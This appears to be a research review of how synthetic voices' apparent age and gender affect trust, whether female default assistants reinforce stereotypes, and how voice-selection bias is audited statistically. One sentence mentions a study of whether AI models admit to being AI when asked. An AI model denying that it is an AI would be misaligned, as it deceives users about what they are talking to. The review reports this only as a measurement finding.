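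Some listeners liked the middle-aged male voice because it sounded knowledgeable. One said it sounded like he "had been doing this for a while". Those who liked the younger female voice tended to call it soft or soothing. If the pattern is real, middle age makes a man's voice sound experienced but not a woman's. The combination of age and gender had no significant direct effect on what people said they would buy, only an indirect one through how persuasive they found the voice.

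Voices that seem warmer can also be less effective. *Warm but Redundant?* (2026) reports two experiments in China, one with 473 older adults and one with 914 people from the general population, in which a chatbot corrected false health information. The researchers varied the voice's age and gender, and whether the chatbot used elderspeak, the simplified and overly caring style that people sometimes use with older people. Middle-aged and feminine voices seemed warmer and created more emotional connection, but they also made the information seem more redundant, and the corrections worked less well. The researchers had not yet finished analyzing whether the redundancy explained the weaker corrections.

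### The listener's age

A listener's age can matter in two ways. Older people might respond differently from younger ones to every AI voice, or each age group might prefer voices of its own age. The second possibility has the same form as the clash effect for gender and tasks, a difference between differences:

own-age preference = (older listeners' rating of the older voice − their rating of the younger voice) − (younger listeners' rating of the older voice − their rating of the younger voice)

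Goodman could test both, because 77 participants were aged 18 to 29 and 73 were aged 65 to 78. The older group was more willing to follow the advice, at 6.07 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale, but didn't report more trust. The difference may not be due to age alone, because the younger participants were students who took part for course credit, while a recruitment company found the older ones and paid them $50.

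Listeners did not consistently prefer voices their own age. Older listeners trusted all four voices about equally. Young women trusted the older male voice least, but they trusted the older female voice as much as the younger female voice. This was hardly a fair test for the older group, though, because they were 70 on average and none of the voices sounded older than 43 on average.

It is also unclear whether a voice should match a listener's actual age or the age they feel. The older participants felt 16% younger than they were, which may be one reason why a voice of their own age wouldn't seem similar to them. How similar people felt to a voice did predict their trust in it, explaining 13% to 21% of the variation in trust. But they rated similarity and trust after hearing the advice, so trusting a voice may have made it seem more similar.

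Other evidence also gives little support to the idea that older people want older voices. The Turkish participants mostly preferred the younger voice. In a study of recorded human speech that Goodman cites, older listeners, too, found younger speakers more trustworthy. Ross and colleagues report that Nicole Holliday's 2023 study of American Siri voices found no significant effects of listeners' demographic characteristics, but that result doesn't tell us how listeners react to a voice that sounds old.

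Listeners can also disagree about how old a voice sounds. In *Robot Age*, Barfield gave the robot Misty an American, Chinese or Mexican origin and accent and asked people to estimate its age. They generally took it for a teenager, but women's estimates were significantly higher than men's. The gap was smaller when the robot had an American accent. So a designer who wants an assistant to sound 50 has to test the voice on listeners, preferably a varied group.

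### Lower pitch changes more than age

Listeners use pitch to judge both age and gender. Low pitch can also suggest authority, and Pias and colleagues cite research in which people with lower voices were more likely to win leadership positions. An experimenter who lowers the pitch to make a voice sound older may therefore also change how listeners judge its gender and authority.

In the Icelandic study, young women had a median pitch of 223 Hz. Lowering that by 12% gives 196 Hz, almost exactly the median for women of 60. The same reduction takes the young men's median from 124 to 109 Hz, although men's pitch rises late in life, so the change imitates ageing only in women. Yet Goodman's listeners heard a slightly larger age gap between the male voices than between the female ones. They may have been relying on a shared idea of how old men sound, or on the slower speech and the wobble.

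A bigger change in pitch would make the age difference clearer but could blur gender. Lowering the woman's voice by 30% gives 156 Hz, where women's and men's pitches overlap. Goodman's smaller change showed a faint sign of this. About 3% of listeners called the younger female voice non-binary and 5% the older one, a difference of only about three people.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an experimenter makes four versions of one male voice, combining high or low pitch with other cues to age, such as slow or rough speech, and listeners rate their trust out of 5:

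| | Higher pitch | Lower pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Young-sounding speed and roughness | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Old-sounding speed and roughness | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Lower pitch raises trust by 0.4 points, and the other cues to old age lower it by 0.2. But an experiment that compared only a high, brisk young voice (3.0) with a low, slow old one (3.2) would seem to show that people trust older voices more.

A better experiment would therefore vary pitch separately from the other cues, within each gender. It could use the four versions of each of a dozen female and a dozen male voices. One group of listeners would estimate the age of every version in years and rate how feminine or masculine and how natural it sounded. The experimenter would keep only the sets of versions whose apparent gender stayed the same and whose estimated ages were decades apart. New listeners in their twenties and seventies would then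 each hear the same words in one version, on subjects that people associate with the young and others that they associate with the old.

Slow speech would still be a problem, since people may dislike it for reasons unrelated to age. Researchers could test whether slowness explained the result by adding a second set of old-sounding voices that are rough but speak at normal speed.

Rızvanoğlu and Yücel used only male voices, but they changed pitch and speed together. Goodman used the same underlying voice throughout and checked how listeners heard its gender, but also changed pitch, speed and wobble together. No experiment discussed here separates the effects of these cues.

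### Why age gets less attention

There is much less evidence on age than on gender, where the evidence includes many thousands of real calls. The largest experiment on age had 914 participants, and Goodman asked people about imagined decisions, as did Pias and colleagues. These experiments could have missed small effects, and they provide little evidence about what people do when their own money or health is at stake.

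One reason is that convincing elderly synthetic voices are hard to make from ordinary stock voices. Pias and colleagues dropped voices meant to sound 60 to 70 years old because listeners in pilot tests had trouble telling their age. Goodman found that slowing speech to less than 80% of normal speed made it sound unnatural. All 60 people who checked the Turkish researchers' voices agreed on the age range, but those voices differed much more in speed.

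Age is also harder to label than gender. More than 90% of Goodman's listeners agreed on each voice's gender, but they split almost evenly on whether the older female voice was a young or a middle-aged adult. That may be why Salesforce's catalogue has no age column. Ross and colleagues report that studies of bias in promptable text-to-speech have often covered only gender, and in only two categories.

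Audits of automated voice selection have the same gap, since none of those cited here has age as its main outcome. Kuan and Lee's audit of Parler-TTS covered only gender. Ross and colleagues asked listeners how old commercial voices sounded, but only as a side question.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests whether speech models adapt their answers to the user's voice, but its only age categories are "child" and "adult". The researchers left out an elderly category because deciding how to adapt answers for older people would require assumptions about their abilities, which might themselves be stereotypes. That concern is reasonable, but without the category the test can't show whether a model treats a 75-year-old differently from a 30-year-old. The test also covers the voices of users rather than the voices that software selects.

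An audit of age would need listeners to estimate each voice's age in years, or a classifier checked against such estimates for both old and young voices. A system that gave every persona, including retired engineers, the voice of a 30-year-old would still pass a gender audit if half the voices were female.

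## Do female default voices strengthen stereotypes outside the conversation?

There is little evidence that female default voices strengthen stereotypes outside the conversation, but few researchers have tested this. In 2019 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, argued that female voice assistants teach people to see women as servile, and others have repeated the claim since. Most of the experiments used to support it measure how people treat the machine. One study of 274 people examined how assistant users treat other people. It found no sign that ordering Siri or Alexa around makes adults ruder, but it did not measure beliefs about women.

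### How assistants came to sound female

Machines spoke in women's voices long before Siri. Bell, in *Bitching Betty Speaks*, describes the calm alto that tells a fighter pilot to pull up. Siri reached the public in 2011 and Alexa in 2014. UNESCO described these two, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana as "exclusively female or female by default" in both name and voice, according to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*. ("Google Assistant" is hardly a woman's name.)

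Companies also presented their assistants as female. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that Alexa called itself "female in character" and that an engineer described Google Assistant as a young woman from Colorado. *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022) reports that the business researchers Ashley Martin and Malia Mason put the share of virtual assistants that are female by default at 90%.

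Siri's default voice varied by country, and in Britain it was originally male. Dag Kittlaus, one of Siri's founders, answered the criticism in 2019 by saying that Siri had been genderless from the beginning and that some countries had male defaults. *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, contrasts Siri with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a 2015 system for helping doctors that had a male voice, and concludes that "women serve and men instruct". One medical system is weak evidence for that rule, though it fits the pattern of role congruity.

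Amazon and Microsoft said that they had chosen what users liked. An Amazon vice president said in 2018 that the company's research had found a woman's voice more "sympathetic" and better received, and a spokesperson said that Alexa's voice had come out on top after many trials. Microsoft called a female voice "the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant. UNESCO had a different explanation. It blamed the shortage of women on the technical teams, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*

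Both explanations could be true, since a mostly male team might decide which voices to try and a panel of users might then choose one. But neither explains why Apple launched the same product with a female voice in one country and a male voice in another. Those choices look more like local decisions about what an assistant should sound like.

Defaults have since changed. By late 2019, Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby had offered male and female voices for years, and Microsoft had just announced a male option for Cortana. In April 2021 Apple gave American users a choice of four Siri voices and stopped preselecting the female one. *Siri, you've changed! Acoustic properties and racialized judgments of voice assistants* (2023) examines the move to four voices. Apple now labels the voices without mentioning gender, and has added one that journalists describe as gender-neutral. Amazon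 wrote into its guidelines for Alexa that the assistant has no gender.

UTS wrote in January 2026 that assistants "almost always default to female". That was a fair description of the American market in 2019, but Siri no longer has a default gender there. Users who have to choose may still pick the female voice they know, so removing the default doesn't necessarily change what most people hear.

### Do users prefer a female voice?

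Survey figures support the companies, but only weakly. For *U.S. Consumers Do Express a Preference for Female Gendered Voice Assistants* (2019), the news site Voicebot and two partners played four voices to 240 people, who rated each from 1 to 5. The synthetic female voice scored 12.5% higher than the synthetic male one. The human voices went the other way, with the man 2.3% ahead. The published percentages imply roughly these scores:

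| | Female voice | Male voice |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Human | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The female synthetic voice scored about a quarter of a point higher than the male one, while the human voices beat the synthetic ones by 1.4 points or more. So in 2019, a company could have pleased users far more by making its voice sound natural than by making it sound female. The test used only one voice of each kind, and the synthetic male voice's score of 2.1 out of 5 suggests that it wasn't very good.

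Women preferred the synthetic female voice almost as strongly as men did, by 11.9% against 14.3%, and people over 60 preferred it more than younger people did. Voicebot suggested that one reason was Americans' familiarity with female assistants, and proposed repeating the test in a country where assistants have male voices. Until someone does, it remains possible that female defaults partly created the preference that companies use to justify them.

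Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, although a local accent affected credibility whatever the voice's gender. Seymour and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners trusted female voices significantly more for assistance than for tasks in which the machine asks people to comply.

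That last result suggests that the preference comes partly from gender stereotypes. Pinelli, Sarda and Bry found that people expected genderless conversational agents to have more masculine characteristics in stereotypically male situations and more feminine ones in stereotypically female situations. The strength of this pattern depended on people's level of hostile sexism. If people already think of assisting as a woman's job, a survey about assistants' voices will partly measure that belief. A company that chooses a voice based on the survey will then be following a stereotype, even if nobody at the company holds it.

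A default voice also amplifies the preference it is based on. If 55% of customers would choose a female voice and the company makes it the default, everyone who leaves the settings alone hears a female voice, so a slim majority's preference determines what nearly all customers hear. Software has a similar effect when it always gives engineers the most likely voice.

Companies may also have had a commercial reason. Martin and Mason analysed 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners and found that people who called theirs "he" or "she" used more language expressing attachment. They argue that companies selling gendered devices get most of the benefit, while society is harmed by the stereotypes. They showed the benefit much more directly than the harm.

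### UNESCO's argument

UNESCO published *I'd Blush If I Could* in May 2019 with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, which promotes women's participation in technology. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which UNESCO still considered submissive.

The report's charge can be set out as an argument:

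1. Voice assistants are female by default.
2. They are servile. They obey every order and put up with insults.
3. People who use them carry this pattern over to women.

Therefore, voice assistants strengthen the belief that women are servile.

Someone could accept that voice assistants are female and servile, which are facts about the product, and still reject the conclusion that they spread a stereotype. That conclusion depends on whether users carry the pattern over to people outside the conversation.

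The claim about servility also covers two behaviors, replying to abuse and obeying orders, and companies can change the first much more than the second. In 2017 journalists found that Alexa, Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant answered sexual remarks in a submissive or coy way, and more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking Apple and Amazon to fix it. The companies rewrote the replies, and when the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, repeated the test in 2020, it found them less passive, according to Mobile Magazine's *Female mobile voice assistants*. But assistants will still have to obey orders, such as a request to set a timer, so better replies to abuse will not solve the problem if the harm comes from giving orders to a female voice.

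Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, described two ways female default voices could affect people. Assistants influence how people speak to female voices, and they model for women how to respond to requests. A man who snaps at Alexa might start snapping at female colleagues, for example, while a girl who grows up with Alexa might learn that women accommodate everybody. A study that measured only how people speak to women would not detect the second effect.

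A third route is through people who overhear. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that using a device alone does not reinforce a social norm. But if somebody insults a female-voiced assistant in front of others, the others may take it as a remark about real women and as a sign that such remarks are acceptable. On this account, use in shared spaces such as living rooms matters more than private use on a phone, and research should focus on bystanders.

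### Do people carry the pattern over to women?

Lima and Morisseau review the debate and find little evidence that people start treating others the way they treat assistants. They add that nobody outside the companies knows how often users insult assistants, because the companies do not release the conversations. Researchers have usually written the insults themselves and recorded the replies, or asked people to judge such exchanges, and neither method shows how users behave at home.

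Burton and Gaskin, in *Thank You, Siri*, came closest to testing whether the way people treat digital assistants affects how they treat each other. They surveyed and observed 274 people, measuring their politeness both in general and towards digital assistants. According to BYU Marriott, their business school at Brigham Young University, they had expected an effect but found little evidence of one.

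This null result counts against the most general version of the worry, that giving a machine curt orders makes people curt with everyone. It is weaker evidence against the UNESCO argument, because a person could remain polite and still come to think that women belong in supporting roles. A measure of general politeness also combines behaviour towards women with behaviour towards men. With a sample of 274, the study had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.17 or larger, so it could have missed a weak link.

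A link would not have proved much either, because rude people may be rude to everyone and everything. Lima and Morisseau describe such a finding by Strait and colleagues (2018), in which people who abused robots were also more often abusive in their other tweets. The researchers attributed this to differences in how antisocial people are, which would explain the link even if robots had made nobody more abusive.

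Some older evidence suggests that people treat machines differently from other people. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) studied conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky and found that insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between humans. They concluded that users knew their words were harmless, and suggested that people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a person. This gives some reason to doubt that behaviour towards machines carries over to people, since someone who swears at Jabberwacky because it can't be hurt has a reason not to swear at a colleague. However, the study used typed text and predates Siri, and synthetic voices sound much more human now.

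Users may not think of a female-sounding assistant as a woman. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite research in which some people regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something different. Seymour and colleagues found that people mostly call assistants "it". But Blakemore describes an experiment at the University of St. Gallen in which listeners assigned a gender at once, even to a voice meant to be neutral, and linked female-sounding voices with words like "delicate". If listeners hear a woman's voice but don't think of the assistant as a woman, its behavior might not affect what they believe about women.

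Martin and Mason's *Hey Siri, I Love You* states in its abstract that gendering technology "reinforces problematic stereotypes". In one experiment, they presented a new car as female, male or genderless and assessed the stereotypes people attached to it. Reese (2023) quotes Martin as saying that people stereotype "their gendered objects" in very traditional ways. This is strong evidence that a gender label triggers stereotypes about a car, but the researchers did not show that people thought differently about women afterwards.

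A voice might strengthen gender stereotypes if it brings them to mind often enough. In *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants*, Dogruel and Joeckel (2024) tested whether male, female and gender-ambiguous voices bring stereotypes to mind, in two online experiments with 140 and 397 people. The results were mixed, with signs of small effects of the voice and none of the topic. The larger experiment had roughly 130 people per voice, so it could easily detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Weak effects might still add up for someone who hears a voice several times a day, but that is a guess, and a single session can't test it.

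If stereotypes carry over from voice assistants to people, the effect should be easiest to find in children, who are still learning what women and machines are like. Seymour and colleagues review research that is mainly about whether children take assistants for people. In one study, young children responded to an assistant's compliments as if they were real, but often explained its cleverer abilities by supposing that a human was involved. In another, children gave progress updates to human partners but dropped them with an assistant, because assistants "do not care much about progress talk". Such distinctions would limit any carry-over, but the studies did not measure what the children thought of girls or women.

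Families also seem to influence the role of a voice assistant more than it influences them. Seymour and colleagues report that households generally fit assistants into their existing hierarchy, contrary to fears in the press that assistants would upset it. This is reassuring about children's manners but less so about gender, because an assistant in a household where the women already do the fetching and reminding would leave that arrangement unchanged.

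A review of 117 papers collected in late 2021 identifies gender as under-researched. Six of the 14 theoretical papers discussed it, so the argument was well developed before researchers had begun much of the measuring. Participants in the reviewed studies came overwhelmingly from North America and Europe. This is a particular problem here because countries with male defaults would make the most informative comparison.

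### Indirect evidence

Several findings make a carry-over more or less plausible without testing it.

The evidence most favourable to UNESCO's view concerns beliefs about people. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments in which 2,774 American adults read a chatbot's response containing a stereotype about gender and mathematics. Politically conservative women judged the stereotype more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. So a humanlike machine can make a stereotype about women more credible to some women, which is close to Corat's worry about what assistants teach women. But this chatbot stated the stereotype outright, whereas a listener would have to infer from the way a default voice behaves that women are servile.

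A machine can also weaken stereotypes. Lima and Morisseau cite Winkle and colleagues (2021), who found that a social robot with feminist behaviour seemed more credible to girls and reduced gender bias in boys. This suggests that a machine's conduct can change what children think about people. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants strengthen stereotypes, because the robot was designed to challenge a bias, whereas Alexa does routine tasks such as reading out the weather. Overt messages can also backfire. In a study of 1,486 Chinese students, also cited by Lima and Morisseau, both women and men found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising.

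Research on entertainment offers mixed evidence. Early experiments suggested that violent video games made players aggressive, but later work has largely revised that conclusion and found that other factors predict violence much better. Lima and Morisseau cite this as a reason not to assume that behaviour towards software carries over to people. But they also cite evidence that sexist content in games does reinforce players' gender biases. And in a 2013 study, men who were high in hostile sexism were more likely to defend the gender status quo after hearing sexist jokes than after neutral jokes or sexist material that wasn't funny. Such games and jokes expose people to sexist content, often in company, while asking a voice assistant to set a timer does not. Insulting the assistant and making the whole family laugh is much closer to the joke experiment, which is another reason to study bystanders.

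The invented-word experiment by Zellou and colleagues shows that listeners use the gender of a voice as a clue to meaning. But the listeners had learned these associations between gender and meaning before they heard WordBot. A test of UNESCO's claim would need to measure whether time with the voice changed the associations.

### A small effect on very many people

People learn what to expect of women from mothers, teachers, colleagues, films and politics. Even if female default voices also shape those expectations, an assistant that mostly plays music and controls the lights is a minor influence by comparison. Lima and Morisseau also warn that a company can reprogram its assistant and win praise without changing its own workplace. They cite a 2023 survey in which 72% of women in technology jobs had experienced sexism at work.

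The usual answer is that a small influence matters when it reaches everyone, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose people's belief that women should serve grew stronger by a hypothetical 0.02 standard deviations. Nobody would notice the change in any individual. But if attitudes follow a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.28% to 2.38%. Blakemore gives a projection of 142 million voice-assistant users in 2022, so the rise would mean about 150,000 more users with views that extreme.

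A small effect on each user could add up across many users, but that effect could reduce stereotypes just as easily as strengthen them. For example, a competent female voice might teach users that women are knowledgeable. The number of users makes the effect worth measuring but is not evidence that it exists.

The other reply is that female defaults reflect stereotypes without adding to them. On this view, companies chose female voices because people already pictured assistants as women, and opinions of women would be the same if the default voices had been male. The evidence on preferences makes the first part credible. The second part is as untested as UNESCO's claim, and a female default could still reinforce a stereotype that people already hold.

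### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would have to assign the voice, because people who choose a female assistant may already differ from those who choose a male one. They could recruit households about to get their first assistant and randomly assign each a female or male voice from a set of at least a dozen of each. The devices would otherwise be identical, with the same wording and abilities. A third group would wait a year for its device, so that researchers could see whether having any assistant changes people.

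The outcome should be how people treat other people. Before the devices arrive, and again after six and twelve months, each member of the household could take part in what looks like an unrelated study. They would give instructions to a human helper, once a woman and once a man, and raters who don't know which device the household has would score how curt they were. Participants could also play the Prisoner's Dilemma from *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* with human partners, and say who they thought suited various jobs. Children would do simpler versions. Testing the whole household would show whether the voice affects the person who gives the orders, girls who take the voice as a model, or those who only listen.

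The measure of spread would again be a difference between differences:

spread = (change towards women − change towards men, in homes with a female voice) − (change towards women − change towards men, in homes with a male voice)

Suppose that after a year, people in the female-voice homes score 0.3 points lower on courtesy towards women and 0.2 lower towards men, while people in the male-voice homes score 0.2 lower towards both. Both groups have become a bit ruder, perhaps from ordering a machine about. In the female-voice homes, courtesy towards women fell by 0.1 more than courtesy towards men, and in the male-voice homes the two fell equally, so the spread is −0.1 − 0 = −0.1. Only that part is related to the voice's gender. Burton and Gaskin asked about the general rudeness, which the formula cancels out.

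The size of the experiment depends on the smallest effect that would matter, which the researchers should agree on with both sides beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about 2 × (2.8/d)² people, or about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, 6,270 for 0.05 and 39,200 for 0.02. Members of a household resemble each other, so if two people take part from each home and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, each group must be 30% larger. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 8,200 people with each kind of voice. That is expensive for a university, but an assistant company could assign the voices at almost no cost and would pay only for the measurements.

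A cheaper study could use Apple's change of April 2021. Americans who set up their first iPhone just before it got a female Siri by default, while those who set one up just after had to choose a voice. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in their later attitudes would be evidence that the default had an effect. The contrast is weak, though, because many in the later group may have chosen a female voice anyway. If 60% did, only 40% would have a different voice from the earlier group, and a true effect of 0.05 would shrink to 0.02. Most people in both groups had also heard female assistants in other people's homes for years. Studying young children when they get their first device would be a cleaner test, but each year more of them have already heard an assistant before anyone can run it.

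## How is automated voice selection audited, and when does a clean result mislead?

An auditor gives the software prompts that evoke a stereotype without stating a gender, labels the resulting voices, and compares them with a baseline. The result can depend on the baseline and on who or what labels the voices. A clean result can also mean that the software could not have failed the test. Most speech-to-speech models, which take in audio and answer in audio, use one fixed voice for everybody, so a test of whether the voice shifts with the topic will come out clean even if the model stereotypes people in other ways.

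### The procedure

An audit has seven steps.

1. Choose the component to test, such as the language model that writes the style prompt or the TTS model that speaks. An audit of the finished product can find a pattern but can't tell which component caused it.
2. Write prompts that carry a stereotyped cue without stating a gender or an age. "Act like a nurse" does this. "Act like a waitress" doesn't, because the word names a gender, so a female voice would simply be a correct reading.
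3. Keep the spoken words the same. Kuan and Lee used the same ten everyday sentences for every occupation, such as a question about whether the library would be open. If the nurse talked about patients and the plumber about pipes, the script could change the voice as well as the style prompt.
4. Generate many clips for each prompt, because the same prompt can give a different voice each time.
5. Label each voice by gender, age or both, using listeners or a classifier.
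6. Compare the shares with a baseline.
7. Test whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce, and measure its size.

The third step is impossible for speaker assignment because the script is the model's only input. Puhach and colleagues came close in one test by using the same sentence pattern throughout ("I am a provider. It defines how I approach life...") and changing only the key word.

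### How many clips, and how many wordings

If a system gives an occupation female voices half the time, the share of female voices in a sample will usually be within 31 percentage points of 50% with 10 clips, 10 points with 100, and 4 points with 500. Puhach and colleagues generated ten clips for each of 26 professions and called a profession gender-inclined if at least seven of the ten voices had the same gender. Nine professions qualified. But if each voice's gender were chosen by a fair coin toss, a profession would qualify 34% of the time, so about nine of the 26 would qualify by chance. Their second run is better evidence of a real inclination, because seven of the nine leaned the same way again.

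More clips don't help much if they reuse the same few phrasings. Kuan and Lee made 500 clips for each of 109 occupations by combining five phrasings, such as "Act like a..." and "Take on the role of a...", with ten spoken sentences and generating each combination ten times. The largest version of Parler-TTS gave the carpenter a female voice in 41% of clips, with a margin of error of 15 points across the five phrasings. If the 500 clips had been independent, the margin would have been about 4 points. Because the phrasing strongly affects the result, an auditor learns less from 500 clips that share five phrasings than from 500 clips with a different phrasing each.

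Results from other tests of AI systems can also depend on how the question is worded. *REALITYTEST* (2026) measured whether models admit to being AI when asked. Question wording explained 26% of the variation for text models and 37% for speech models, while the choice of model explained 18% and 10%, respectively.

Real personas also combine several cues, and testing them one at a time can miss how they interact. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 69 words for status, career and personality individually, with 100 clips each, and then combined the most strongly gendered ones. With the TTS model PromptTTS++, "nurse" alone produced a female voice 99% of the time, but a high-status, reckless nurse had one only 17% of the time. An auditor who tested only "nurse" would usually predict the wrong gender for that character.

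### Classifiers or listeners

Stereotypes concern what people hear, so listeners are the natural judges, but hiring them is expensive. Kuan and Lee paid three people $18 each to label 400 clips. At that rate, labelling all 218,000 of their occupation clips would have cost about $29,000. Like most auditors, they used a gender classifier instead and checked it against listeners' judgments.

In that check, the classifier matched the majority of the three listeners on 391 of 400 clips (98%), about as often as the listeners agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues checked 1,330 clips by hand and agreed with their classifier on 95% of them. In *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report 100% agreement between a classifier and the intended gender of their synthetic voices.

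These rates are less reassuring than they look because they cover only some kinds of clips. Kim and colleagues excluded every clip on which their three raters disagreed, so the 100% applies only to voices that all three heard the same way. Kuan and Lee's listeners heard only clips made without a style prompt. Nobody checked whether the classifier does as well on the voice a model produces for "Act like a fisherman", which may be rougher or older than the default.

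Labelling errors can also hide a stereotype. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of female voices as male and 5% of male voices as female. An occupation with 99% female voices will seem to have 94%, while one with 50% will still seem to have 50%. Symmetrical errors therefore make stereotyped choices look milder than they are. If the classifier makes more mistakes in one direction, and more often for some occupations than for others, it can create an apparent difference between occupations that listeners would not hear.

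Binary labels are another limitation. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) defines an ambiguous voice as either one that a single listener can't classify with certainty or one that listeners as a group are equally likely to call male or female. A classifier that outputs only "male" or "female" can't record either kind. If a system gave every persona an ambiguous voice, the audit would still report some split between male and female, which would depend on the classifier.

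The labels usually cover only gender. Listeners also assign race and region to synthetic voices, according to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI*, and a gender classifier records neither. Age labels exist, but they are rough. The classifier that Kuan and Lee used comes from *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (2023), which reports at least 91% accuracy in telling female, male and child voices apart and an average age error of 7 to 11 years. That is accurate enough to tell a 30-year-old from a 70-year-old, but not to separate single clips as close in age as Goodman's two male voices, which sounded nine years apart.

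### Three baselines, three verdicts

In an invented example, a selector chooses a voice for an engineer persona 100 times and picks a male voice 80 times. Whether that is too many depends on how many male voices the auditor expected. The z-score measures the gap in standard errors, the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

z = (observed − expected) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of draws and p the male share under the baseline. By convention, a z-score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant. With equal shares, the auditor would expect 50 male voices with a standard error of 5, so 80 gives a z-score of 30/5 = 6.

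| Baseline | Expected male share | z-score for 80 out of 100 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 6.0 | Large excess of male voices |
| The system's neutral default | 71% | 2.0 | Borderline |
| The real workforce | 85% | −1.4 | No excess |

The same 80 voices can be strong evidence of stereotyping, weak evidence, or none, depending on the baseline, because each baseline is based on a different assumption about what a fair selector would do.

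Chen and colleagues use equal shares of male and female voices as their baseline, which implies that the job should not affect the voice. This suits anyone who wants listeners to hear as many female engineers as male ones, but it attributes any imbalance to the job. If a model gives 80% male voices whatever the prompt, an audit against equal shares will report a male bias for engineers, for nurses and for people in general.

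Under a workforce baseline, a selector counts as fair if its choices match the current makeup of the workforce. Such a selector doesn't exaggerate existing imbalances, but it reproduces any that discrimination has caused. The right baseline figure also depends on the country and the year.

Comparing a system's choices with its neutral default measures only how much the job changes the choice of voice, and assumes that the system's ordinary behaviour is acceptable. Kuan and Lee use this baseline to isolate the effect of occupation. Its weakness is that a system that gives everybody a male voice will pass, because it gives engineers male voices no more often than it does by default.

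A neutral default is also hard to pin down. The 71% in the example is the male share that Puhach and colleagues measured for the speech model Bark on the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in phonetics. When they used a statistical model to account for the text and the speaker settings, they estimated Bark's male share at only about 54%. With 54% as the baseline, the invented selector's z-score would be 5.2 instead of 2.0. If the auditor had instead estimated the 71% from just 100 neutral clips, chance would affect both the baseline and the selector's male share, and the z-score would fall to about 1.5.

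Without a style prompt, the four versions of Parler-TTS that Kuan and Lee tested produced 12%, 21%, 71% and 76% female voices, although women's voices made up about 44% of the training hours for each. The share also varied between neutral style prompts. In the largest version, "The sun set behind the mountains, casting long shadows over the valley" gave 37% female voices, while a sentence about a brilliant orange and pink sunset gave 97%.

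Kuan and Lee compared each occupation with three control groups: an empty style prompt, phrases such as "Act like a person", and neutral sentences. The result sometimes depends on which control is used. In one version of Parler-TTS, the voice for "editor" was female 67% of the time. That is a strong female bias compared with the empty prompt (21% female), but not significantly different from the neutral sentences (about 64% on average). A careful auditor reports all three comparisons, because choosing one after seeing the results can determine the conclusion.

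A baseline can also enter a formula unnoticed. Chen and colleagues measure how two cues interact by converting the female share P into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50%. They then subtract the sum of the two single-cue values from the value for the combination:

interaction = L(both cues) − [L(first cue) + L(second cue)]

This works if the model's default is 50% female. If the default is instead 76% female, as in the largest Parler-TTS, and neither cue has any effect, all three values will be about 1.1. The formula will then give 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1, an apparent interaction between two cues that do nothing. Chen and colleagues require a magnitude above 1.0, along with statistical significance, to count an interaction as moderate. Some of their interactions are at least three times that size, too large for the default to explain, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.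 Subtracting the model's own default from each value would fix the problem.

### Chance and size

Kuan and Lee use a chi-square test to compare the voices generated for an occupation with those of a control group. The test checks whether chance could explain a difference in a table of counts, as the z-score does for a single share. The largest Parler-TTS model produced about 306 female and 194 male voices for "manager", and about 379 female and 121 male voices with no style prompt. If the prompt made no difference, we would expect about 342.5 female and 157.5 male voices in each group. The test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the four results. The total here is about 25, and chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the word "manager" almost certainly changed the voices.

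The total doesn't show which gender gained, so Kuan and Lee also report standardised residuals:

residual = (observed − expected) / √expected

For male managers, that is 36.5 / 12.5, or about 2.9, where a positive value means more voices of that gender than expected. The researchers record this as a bias towards men, even though 61% of the manager voices were female. With equal shares as the baseline, the same result would be a bias towards women.

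Residuals grow with the number of clips, so a large one may reflect a large sample as much as a large effect. An odds ratio doesn't grow this way. The odds of a male voice are the number of male voices divided by the number of female ones. They were 194/306, or 0.63, for managers and 121/379, or 0.32, for the default. The odds ratio is therefore about 2, meaning that the word "manager" roughly doubled the odds of a male voice.

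Odds ratios are easy to misread, though, because odds are not probabilities. An odds ratio of 24 can describe a rise from 1% to about 20%, or from 50% to 96%. Odds ratios can become enormous when a percentage is near 0% or 100%. Kim and colleagues report an odds ratio of 42,434 for a model that made the same kind of choice in 95% of cases. Anyone reporting an odds ratio should give the percentages as well.

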